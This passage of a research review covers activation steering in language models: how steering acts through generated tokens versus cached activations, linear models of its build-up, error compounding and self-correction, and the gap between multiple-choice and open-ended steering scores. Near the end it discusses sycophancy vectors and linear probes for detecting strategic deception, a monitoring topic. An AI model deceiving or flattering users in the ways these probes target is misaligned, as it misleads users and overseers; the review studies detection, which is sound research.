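| Continuation from a fixed prefix, vector on the prefix as well | open after the prefix | open from the start |
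| Full rollout | open | open |

Two teacher-forced scores of the same vector can therefore disagree. When a researcher runs a whole response through the model in a single pass and adds the vector at every position, steering at earlier positions also affects later predictions through the cached activations. To measure only the direct effect, the researcher has to steer one position per run. Cheng and colleagues used a single pass over the steered model's own response, added the vector throughout, and compared the predictions with those of an unsteered run, so their importance scores at late positions include effects carried through the cache.

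Steering the prompt partly tests how steering acts through cached activations in free generation. The prompt's tokens are fixed, so a vector added to any of them except the last can initially affect the response only through the cache. In experiments on verb tense by Klerings and colleagues, steering the prompt worked only when the model had to repeat a sentence from the prompt, which requires reading the verb's cached activations. Steering the generated tokens worked better on both of their tasks.

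Steering can also have little effect through cached activations. *VERS* adds a vector only at the paragraph breaks in a model's written reasoning. In paired runs over identical answers, the vector strongly changed predictions at the roughly 1% of tokens directly after a steered break, but barely changed them at the other tokens, which it could reach only through the cache. Yet when the model generated freely, the vector shortened its answers to a set of school mathematics problems by 45.8%. This is probably because the vector changes how a paragraph opens, say from "Wait" to "Therefore", and the rest of the paragraph follows from the opening.

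Full steering alters far more of the cache. Ignoring normalisation, consider one attention head just above the steered layer, and suppose that its attention weights $w_i$, which sum to 1, stay the same. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of steered positions and $W_V$ the matrix that turns a hidden state into a value, steering shifts the head's output by

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} w_i\Big)\,\alpha\, W_V r$$

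Steered cached values shift an attention head's output in proportion to the share of attention that falls on steered positions. If only paragraph breaks are steered and they receive 1% of the attention, the shift is 1% of its maximum. If every generated token is steered, the share may grow as the response fills more of the context, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the cached values can't shift a single head's output without limit. Any unlimited growth would have to come from later layers, changed attention weights or the generated tokens.

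### A linear model of how steering builds up

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues model how the effect of steering accumulates over a rollout. At each token they project the residual stream onto the steering direction and express the result in standard deviations from its usual value. They call this number the alignment, $\hat{s}_t$. Without steering it settles at a baseline $\beta_0$, and they assume a simple rule for its distance from that baseline:

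$$\hat{s}_{t+1} - \beta_0 = \phi\,(\hat{s}_t - \beta_0) + g\,m_t + \eta_t$$

The persistence $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of this distance that carries over to the next token. The gain $g$ is the shift from steering one token, $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is steered and 0 otherwise, and $\eta_t$ is random noise with mean zero.

Let $d_t$ be the average difference in alignment between a steered and an unsteered rollout. The baseline cancels, which leaves $d_{t+1} = \phi d_t + g m_t$. After $n$ steered tokens in a row, the difference is

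$$d_n = g\,\frac{1-\phi^n}{1-\phi} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{g}{1-\phi}$$

With an illustrative persistence of 0.9 and a gain of 0.2, steering a single token shifts alignment by 0.2, and the shift then fades. If steering continues, the shift levels off at 2.0, ten times as large.

| Tokens since steering began | Shift if only the first token is steered | Shift if every token is steered |
|---|---|---|
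| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 1.76 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.00 |

The long-run shift depends heavily on persistence, which a one-step test does not measure. With the same gain, the shift under continued steering would settle at 0.4 if persistence were 0.5 and at 4.0 if it were 0.95.

In this set-up, all of the build-up has to pass through the token channel. Eshraghi and colleagues add the vector only at the sixteenth layer and read the alignment there, just before adding the vector for the current token. Earlier steering changes the cache only above that layer, so those changes cannot affect the reading. Running the steered model over fixed text would therefore give exactly the same alignment readings as running it without steering, and a researcher who measured the gain this way would get zero, however strongly the vector acted in a rollout. Reading the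 alignment at a higher layer would also capture effects from the cache channel.

The researchers assume linearity to prove that a controller which decides when to steer stays stable. They call the proof a certificate for the approximation, not a guarantee for the full decoding process. There are reasons to doubt that the real response is linear. A change in probabilities affects the text only when it changes which token the model draws, and the behavioural experiments used a sampling temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always draws the most probable token. A small amount of steering therefore usually leaves the text unchanged and occasionally replaces a word, although the average over many rollouts may still change smoothly. The researchers also rescaled each steered activation to its original length and capped its projection onto the steering direction, so the shift could not keep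 growing in proportion to the steering strength.

The model also implies that every steered token adds the same amount, so steering half of the tokens should give half of the long-run shift on average. In the experiments, the feedback controller steered about half of the tokens and obtained 89–92% of the effect of full steering on emotional tone. This does not refute the equation, because the effect is a classifier's score of the text rather than the alignment itself. But it fits the paper's explanation that steering matters more at some tokens than at others. The equation is more useful for explaining why one-step and long-run effects can differ than for predicting the size of either.

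### When steering one token can replace a prompt token

A prompt also affects the whole response without an intervention at each step, because later tokens keep attending to it. Zhu and Zhu asked whether a steered token can do the same. They proved that, for a single attention head, steering an existing token can produce exactly the same output as adding a prompt token.

Let $a_j$ be the head's unnormalised attention weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ the value there. Let $n$ be the last token of the input and $p$ the added prompt token, and let $A$ and $Z$ be the sums of $a_j v_j$ and of $a_j$ over the rest of the context. Adding the prompt token gives the output

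$$o_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{A + a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{Z + a_n + a_p}$$

Steering adds no position, but it changes the weight and value of token $n$ to some $a'$ and $v'$:

$$o_{\text{steer}} = \frac{A + a' v'}{Z + a'}$$

The two outputs are equal if the steered token takes on the combined weight of both tokens and the weighted average of their values:

$$a' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

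Suppose the last input token has weight 1, the prompt token 3 and the rest of the context 6. The steered token must then have weight 4, which keeps the total at 10, and its value must be a quarter of its old value plus three quarters of the prompt token's value.

One vector can do both jobs. If $h_n$ and $h_p$ are the hidden states of the two tokens, take

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_n + a_p}\,(h_p - h_n) + c\,z$$

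The first term moves the value to $v'$. The value matrix maps the direction $z$ to zero, so adding a multiple of $z$ doesn't change the value, and the researcher can choose $c$ to bring the weight to $a'$. This works only if moving along $z$ changes how well the token's key matches the current query. The theorem requires such a direction to exist.

The proof covers one head in one layer, at one position that reads the context, and keeps all other hidden states as they were before the intervention. When Zhu and Zhu extend it to several tokens, they also give the prompted and steered models the same continuation. In a real rollout, a prompt token changes the hidden states of all the tokens after it, those changes affect further positions and layers, and the two models may soon write different words. The theorem therefore describes the effect through cached activations at a single moment and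 leaves out the effect through generated tokens. Zhu and Zhu suggest that one could look for a separate matching vector at each layer, but they do not claim that the whole model would then behave as if prompted.

Even with the context fixed, the match can fail at the next token, because the researcher built the vector for one query and a later position has a different one. The match remains exact if the query has changed only in certain directions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. With one prompt token and one steered token, this set has at most two fewer dimensions than the full query space. Each additional prompt or steered token can lower the set's dimension by one more.

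Zhu and Zhu tested this in OLMo 3 7B on 100 examples, using the model's real attention computation, which includes normalisation and position information that the proof leaves out. The set of safe directions shrank as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens, and the difference between prompted and steered outputs tended to grow. This happened both when they steered more of the input and when they also steered generated tokens. Full steering therefore imitates a prompt less well than steering one token does, at least in attention outputs. Because of this, they tried steering only the first few tokens, which often kept much of the behavioural effect.

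### A replay that separates the channels

In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a prompt asking how to make a dangerous drug. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. It may have kept refusing because "Sorry" usually introduces a refusal, or because it still attended to the altered cache at every later token. Zhu and Zhu say their behavioural experiments do not distinguish between a lasting internal state and an effect carried forward by the generated tokens.

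Researchers can separate the effect of steering through tokens from its effect through cached activations by replaying text. They take one text that the model wrote with steering and one that it wrote without, and run each through the model twice, once with the steering vector and once without, to build a steered and an unsteered cache. They then turn the vector off to remove its direct effect and measure the same quantity $m$, such as the log-odds of a refusal, for all four combinations of text and cache.

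| | Unsteered cache | Steered cache |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered text | $m_{00}$, the baseline | $m_{01}$, cache channel only |
| Steered text | $m_{10}$, token channel only | $m_{11}$, both channels |

The token effect is $m_{10} - m_{00}$ and the cache effect is $m_{01} - m_{00}$. If the channels simply add up, $m_{11}$ exceeds the baseline by the sum of the two effects. Any difference from that sum is an interaction, for instance if a steered cache matters more when the words agree with it:

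$$m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}$$

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran all four combinations. They made a steering vector from passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. The model then wrote six short passages about each of two meaningless places with labels like "Zone K7", and Berg and Kaiser steered it for only one of them. They then turned the vector off, asked the model which zone it would continue in, and measured how much higher the log probability of the steered zone's label was than that of the other label.

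In OLMo-2-32B, the steered text moved the choice even when Berg and Kaiser rebuilt the cache without steering, so steering affected the choice through the tokens. Keeping the original steered cache moved the choice further. In a second experiment, the model wrote all passages without steering, and Berg and Kaiser added the vector only while building the cache. The choice still shifted with the vector's strength and sign, while random directions of the same length had much smaller effects. Both the text and the cache influenced the choice in five of the seven models tested. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust cache effect.

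The size of the cache effect differed detectably between steered and unsteered text in only three models, and by 11–16%, so the effects of the text and the cache were close to additive in this task. This is evidence against the model reacting to the mismatch between a steered cache and unsteered text, a combination that would not arise in an ordinary rollout. Reversing the vector's sign while rebuilding the cache could even reverse the model's preference, although the text still favoured the other choice.

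Steering can act through the cache without changing the output. In one session, the model's preference for the steered zone was 1.78 nats (odds of about 6 to 1) with the unsteered cache and 3.53 nats (about 34 to 1) with the steered cache, but the model named the same zone both times.

The cache channel seems to vary with the model, the behaviour being steered and the stage of training. Berg and Kaiser combined the keys from one cache with the values from the other, and found that keys carried most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values in Qwen3-14B, and both in OLMo-2-32B. Cheng and colleagues, who studied refusal, found that steering made little use of keys in any of their models. When four versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training read the same steered text, both channels were weak in the base model and grew mainly during preference optimisation, which trains the model towards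 the better of two answers.

Across the seven models, steering one passage at full strength generally had a larger effect than steering six passages at one sixth of the strength each. Under the linear model, effects are proportional to strength and add up over passages, so the two would be equal. Attention may explain the difference, because a head averages over the positions it reads instead of summing them.

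In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran the half of the replay that uses unsteered text. They added a vector for a concept such as "death" to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a fixed first exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how a model could read its earlier states from the cache, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. On questions with clear factual answers, it moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. A change in the cache can therefore have almost no visible effect until later text makes it relevant, and a test on fixed text that never makes it relevant will miss the effect.

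An answer can also depend on steering that continues while the model responds, rather than on lasting information in the cache. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), this seemed to be the case when a model guessed which concept had been injected.

Berg and Kaiser's result covers a single choice between two labels, made after the steering had stopped, so it doesn't show how much each channel contributes over a long response. To test this, a researcher could turn the vector off and let the model continue from each of the four combinations of text and cache. The first new token would still separate the effects of the two channels. After that, the four texts diverge and the new tokens also carry the effect forward, so later differences show the total effect of each starting point. For the refusal above, the researcher could supply "Sorry" with an unsteered cache and count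 how often the model goes on to refuse, then do the same with a compliant opening and the steered cache.

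## When models correct errors and when they repeat them

Whether small errors compound depends largely on whether the model recovers from them. In experiments, language models have carried some of their own errors forward for the rest of a run. They have also sometimes stopped mid-answer to correct themselves, even while a researcher was still adding the steering vector that caused the error.

### The exposure-bias dispute

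The early measurements came from a dispute about exposure bias, the mismatch between training a model on real text and having it generate from its own. Many researchers had designed training methods to remove this mismatch, but few had measured its effect. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles continue prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had sampled itself. If errors accumulated, the continuations of the model's own prefixes should have been worse, and the gap should have grown with prefix length. Standard scores for the next 20 tokens differed by about 1% at most, and the gap did not grow between prefixes of 20 and 60 tokens. Human ratings differed by about 1% for quality and 3% for how well the continuation fitted its context.

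Shuffling the words of a real prefix did more harm. Continuations of intact prefixes scored 6–10% higher than continuations of shuffled ones on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text. But this gap shrank as the model generated more text, an effect He and colleagues called self-recovery.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion by treating generation as imitation learning. The learner was the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and the expert was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The learner continued 50-token openings up to a length of 512 tokens, and they measured how far its predictions were from the expert's. With greedy decoding, the total error was 61% larger than it would have been without compounding, at the learner's error rate on real text. This excess fell to 39% with sampling at temperature 1 and to 25% at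 temperature 1.2. Perplexity on real text is the same for all decoding methods, so it does not measure these differences.

Arora and colleagues describe the accumulated error as growing near-quadratically. The curve may have that shape, but the error is far below the worst case. At 512 tokens, the quadratic bound allows 512 times the error of a model whose mistakes do not compound, and greedy decoding produced about 1.6 times that error.

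The two results also conflict less than they seem to. He et al. sampled at random and scored short continuations, while the largest excesses in the later study came from greedy decoding and a related search method, which made GPT-2 repeat itself. In one example, it repeatedly wrote the same sentence about a naval blockade. Both studies used small models trained only to predict the next token, so their numbers are weak evidence about current models.

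### Repetition on a long, simple task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running sum and write down only the new sum. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main comparison, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

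A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous sum correctly, even when that sum was already wrong, so one mistake did not automatically lower the later scores. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on, which could be due to the longer context or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and let the model continue.

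With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Larger models declined less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. Planted errors lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token training, because another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a history full of wrong sums.

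Gemma 3 12B became more accurate when it saw only its most recent turns, and its accuracy improved more when it saw fewer of them. Shortening the context suits this task unusually well because the next step needs only the dictionary and the last sum. Telling models to check their earlier sums at every turn worked less well. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner.

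In thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not depend on how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The chat history also leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh, and the reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but in that test the history had to include the earlier reasoning, with errors written into it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the difference comes from the training or from leaving out earlier reasoning.

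Some evidence points to the same effect outside this task. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that changing the correctness of a model's earlier answers changed its later accuracy, separately from text length. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated agent failures on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They warn that judging whether a step in such tasks is correct is subjective.

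### Errors that persist without multiplying

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag any code it had seen before. Over 20 runs, the error rate for spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The error rate for copying and adding changed little, and the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

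Self-conditioning may not be needed to explain the late rise. Some codes recurred only after 150 or 300 steps, so these harder cases could not occur early. False alarms on new codes also rose, from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps whose history contained no errors of any kind, though this comparison is based on three errors before the midpoint and five after it.

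Serval then added 10 to the count in the model's own line at about step 100, before the line entered the history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and had not returned to the true one 20 steps later. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, all those later steps would be correct, because the model kept adding 1. A wrong value can therefore persist and make the final count wrong even if it doesn't make new mistakes more likely.

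The model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs when a reminder of the correct value came before every message. In a harder test with irrelevant text before each message, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs, and a repeated reminder prevented all of these failures. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. Because the reminders contained the true value, these tests show that the model can use a correction but don't establish whether it can find the mistake itself.

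### Removing the error from the record

Shortening the context worked in the running-sum task partly because each turn brought a new word. An agent that retries a failed action doesn't get new input of this kind. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) used teacher forcing to test six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on prepared transcripts in which the model's tool call had just failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the transcript recorded the call and its error message. Replacing the error with a neutral message had nearly the same effect, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the increase to the presence of the call's text alone.

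In free generation, deleting the failed call made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent. The deletion restored the context in which the model had chosen that call. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the measured effect. These models are far smaller than those that usually run agents today, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

An agent's mistake can also change a database or a file, and editing the transcript does not undo that change. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) restored 319 saved states in which one agent had stored a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of the remaining targets right after a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% after a neutral note. When the researchers rewrote the transcript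 as if the first agent had stored the right value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. Both the corrective note and the rewritten transcript put the right value in the context. The rewritten transcript may have made the faulty step look finished, but Pakhomov and colleagues leave this explanation open.

### Correction while steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correct errors whose cause is still present. They took their steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, or latents, only a few of which are active at once. Each latent has its own direction in the residual stream.

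The models answered 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, under full steering with a latent unrelated to the question. Because latents differ in how strongly they affect the output, the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each one until a judge model gave first attempts an average score of about 30 out of 100. The judge also split a response into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, for instance with "wait, that's not right".

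Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% of all responses its last attempt also scored higher than its first. Asked how to calculate a probability while a latent for body positions was active, it wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave an explanation that scored 75 points but included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Model size may explain the difference, but the experiment included only one large model, and its training also differs from that of the others. The judge did not count unannounced corrections.

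McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its activations on questions paired with their own answers and on questions paired with answers to other questions. They picked out 26 latents and set them to zero during steering.

| Llama-3.3-70B under full steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
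| 26 random latents of similar activity set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt tells the model to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The selected latents contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. Only about half of the latents were more active on mismatched answers, so the group doesn't simply detect off-topic text. On 20 new questions, setting all 26 latents to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 responses to 9. These counts are too small to confirm the effect.

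A further test separated the effect of the off-topic text from that of the steering. The researchers supplied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered answer and let the unsteered model continue, so the cache held no trace of the vector and the error could act only through the tokens. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When steering stayed on throughout, the model restarted in only 2–3% of responses to the same questions, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction. Continued steering seems to make corrections less frequent and less likely to improve the answer, although the rates are not strictly comparable because the steered runs did not start from the same prefixes.

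Once the model has restarted, its own on-topic words may help it stay on topic. In 447 successful cases, the text after the correction scored 54.5 on average, even though steering continued. Steered text scored 30.4 when it followed an on-topic prefix of the same length from the unsteered model, and 8.7 with no prefix. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process. Part of it may also be a selection effect, since the 447 cases included only those in which the second attempt was better than the first.

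### What decides between correction and repetition

Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on whether the error conflicts with the rest of the context. A paragraph about body positions is out of place in an answer about probability, but a ledger count that is too high by 10 can agree with the line before it, and only a recount of the whole ledger would expose it. A model can also recognise an error and still fail to recover from it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large models were almost perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful, yet did worse when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. When the irrelevant thoughts were short, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

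Whether a model corrects an error also depends on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle the same error in a user's message and in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises the results as an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across fourteen open models, meaning that they often left an error alone in their own text although they could correct it in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this rate by 89.3%, so the models could evidently make many of these corrections but rarely began one. *Self-Correction Bench* links this to training data with few examples of a writer correcting an error.

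Training on examples of self-correction can make a model start corrections more often without making it better at them. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic answers that go off topic and then recover. The steered model restarted more often when the training data contained more of these answers, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They did not steer the model during training, though doing so might have taught it to correct itself under steering. Training for long reasoning appears to help more on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, after a detected failure, thinking models reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. The ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, which the study classes as a pattern-matching task.

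The third factor is whether the cause of the error is still active. After a planted error, the model runs without steering, so it only has to overcome the earlier text to correct itself. Under full steering, the vector also acts on every token of the correction. In a separate test of ten steering strengths, Llama-3.3-70B restarted most often slightly below the calibrated strength, while stronger steering made the text repetitive and recovery less likely. How often an unsteered model corrects off-topic text is therefore a poor estimate of how often a steered model will recover in a full rollout. Fixed-text scoring cannot measure recovery in either case, because the next token comes from the supplied text even if the model gives "Wait" a high probability.

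## Steering scores, probes and circuits measured on fixed text

The quickest way to score a steering vector is a multiple-choice test. Researchers supply a question with answers (A) and (B) and measure how much the vector raises the probability of the desired letter. The test needs only one forward pass per question and no judge, but it covers a single response token, so the score can't reflect how the model's own output affects what it writes next.

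Many researchers also build their steering vectors from questions of this kind. Contrastive activation addition, a common method introduced by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues in 2024, does this. Such a vector may pick up the answer format along with the behaviour, and both would raise its score on a test in the same format.

### What an answer-letter score tracks

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether such vectors change a model's judgement or only its choice of letter. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes a behaviour in a setting and labels it taboo, normal or expected, depending on the circumstances. They built three vectors for each model, meant to move its answer from taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. While they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the layer,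 position and steering strength fixed and changed only what the letters stood for. A vector towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it acts on meaning, but should still favour C if it acts on the letter.

The table shows how much steering raised the log-probability of the target option relative to the option it was meant to replace. The values are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

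| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The score depended mostly on the letter. If a vector only raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount, the last column would be about 0 in the three tests that swap two letters and about −1.5 in the two that move all three. Most of the measured values are higher, so the vectors probably also carry some of the intended meaning, though far less than the 4.63 in the first row suggests.

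In further tests, the letters mattered more than the order of the rows on the page. When Gao and colleagues renamed the options X, Y and Z, or 1, 2 and 3, the vectors still favoured the name at the same place in the series, but more weakly. The original vectors came from activations just before the answer, after the model had read the options. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before the options, lost 98% of the letter effect, but they also barely moved the model towards the intended meaning.

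The result varies by dataset and model. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, scores followed the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen2.5-7B. On Social Chemistry 101, which rates actions as bad, ok or good, the average score followed the meaning under every relabelling. Averaging vectors built under all six letter assignments reduced the dependence on letters in all four models. Researchers can therefore check for the problem and partly correct it with little extra work.

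Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report a similar effect in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with another kind of vector, built to make a model carry out a task such as translation. When they changed which labels stood for the answers, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

### From letters to open answers

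Even a letter score that follows the meaning can be a poor guide to what the model writes. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) to two Llama 2 Chat models. They compared the letter scores with generated answers, which three judge models rated from 0 to 10 for the relevant behaviour.

| Behaviour | Letter score, 7B | Letter score, 13B | Open answers, 7B | Open answers, 13B |
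|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 | +3.81 | +0.29 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | +2.80 | +3.76 | −0.36 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | +1.74 | +0.49 |

In the open answers, only the increases of 2.72 and 1.74 are clearly different from zero. The refusal vector raised the letter score strongly in both models without making either refuse more, and the sycophancy vector did nearly the reverse. Dependence on particular letters does not explain the refusal result, because swapping A and B left 94–110% of the letter effect in place for hallucination and refusal. Weak steering does not explain it either, since the open-ended test used twice the strength. But the two tests also used different prompts, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from generation itself.

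Pres and colleagues had warned of this in 2024, when most evaluations of steering relied on multiple-choice scores or a few chosen examples. They said a test should use open-ended contexts like those in which people will use the model, and should consider the model's probabilities as well as the text it samples. It should also allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

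Their own test only partly met the first requirement. They used 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, had GPT-4 write one answer that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each answer in Llama 2 7B Chat. This removes the answer letters but still scores fixed text that Llama did not generate, and Pres and colleagues list the use of GPT-4's answers as a limitation. The test did show that the vector for short-sightedness made both short-sighted and far-sighted answers less likely, which would not have been visible in a single score. The vector's apparent success at suppressing one kind of answer was therefore part of a general fall in likelihood.

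Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering vectors on longer generated text. They steered thirteen open models as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers, with limits of 50, 150 and 300 tokens. Moderate steering changed the sentiment, topic and readability of the summaries. In Llama 3 1B, for example, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompting for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27.

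Above a steering strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts in their summaries that suited the vector, more often for sentiment than for readability. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. In Llama 3 8B, a topic vector at strength 5 damaged the text so badly that the topic score fell too. Larger models withstood strong steering better. Moderate steering combined with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality. A test that scores only answer letters could not have detected the invented facts or the repetition at the same strengths.

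### How much text current evaluation suites score

Two large evaluation suites now score generated text, but most of it is short. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering towards 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The steered model answers everyday instructions in up to 128 tokens, and a judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.89, the best steering vectors 0.54, and vectors computed as a difference of averages 0.24.

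*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope. It compares 23 methods on the same three judged scores and adds tests of side effects, some of which need longer answers.

| Test | What the score is based on | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, all steering scores | generated text | 128 tokens |
| SteerScope: concept, relevance, fluency | generated text | 128 tokens |
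| SteerScope: harmful requests and needless refusals | generated text | 150 tokens |
| SteerScope: mathematics, detailed instructions | generated text | 1,024 tokens |
| SteerScope: knowledge, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness | scores of supplied answers | none |

The last row supplies five of the eleven measures that SteerScope averages into its side-effect score. A steering vector could leave a model's choice among four answers unchanged and still cause errors when the model explains the same facts in its own words. SteerScope's main conclusion is that no activation steering method got more of the concept into the text than the prompting baseline without also causing more side effects on average. This held for nearly all of the random weightings of the eleven measures that Yang and colleagues tried, so it does not depend much on the mix of measures.

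The length limits matter if errors persist, because a suite that stops at 128 tokens would mostly miss this kind of fault. At the earlier error rate of 0.001 per token, with no recovery, about 6% of the tokens in a 128-token answer would come after the first error, compared with 37% in a 1,024-token answer.

AxBench also includes the single-vector behaviour cloning discussed earlier, which trains a vector by gradient descent to make example answers more probable. These vectors averaged only 0.03 in generation. In SteerScope, the same method expressed the concept much better, gaining 0.71 on the two-point scale in the smaller Gemma model, but relevance fell by 0.54 and fluency by 0.35. A method with the same training objective and a more flexible intervention averaged 0.74 in AxBench, so training on supplied answers can't fully explain the single vectors' poor results. A single vector may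 be too limited to reproduce the example answers.

### Probes

Probes raise a different problem, because researchers use them on unsteered models. Running an unsteered model over an answer it generated earlier, with the same prompt, reproduces the activations it had while writing, apart from rounding. Researchers can therefore test a probe on saved text, but only if the model itself would write that text.

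Natural examples of behaviours like deception are hard to collect because models seldom produce them on request. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* notes that earlier work on detecting falsehoods generally tested probes on off-policy responses written by people. A probe trained on such responses may learn to recognise their wording and miss the same behaviour when the model words it differently.

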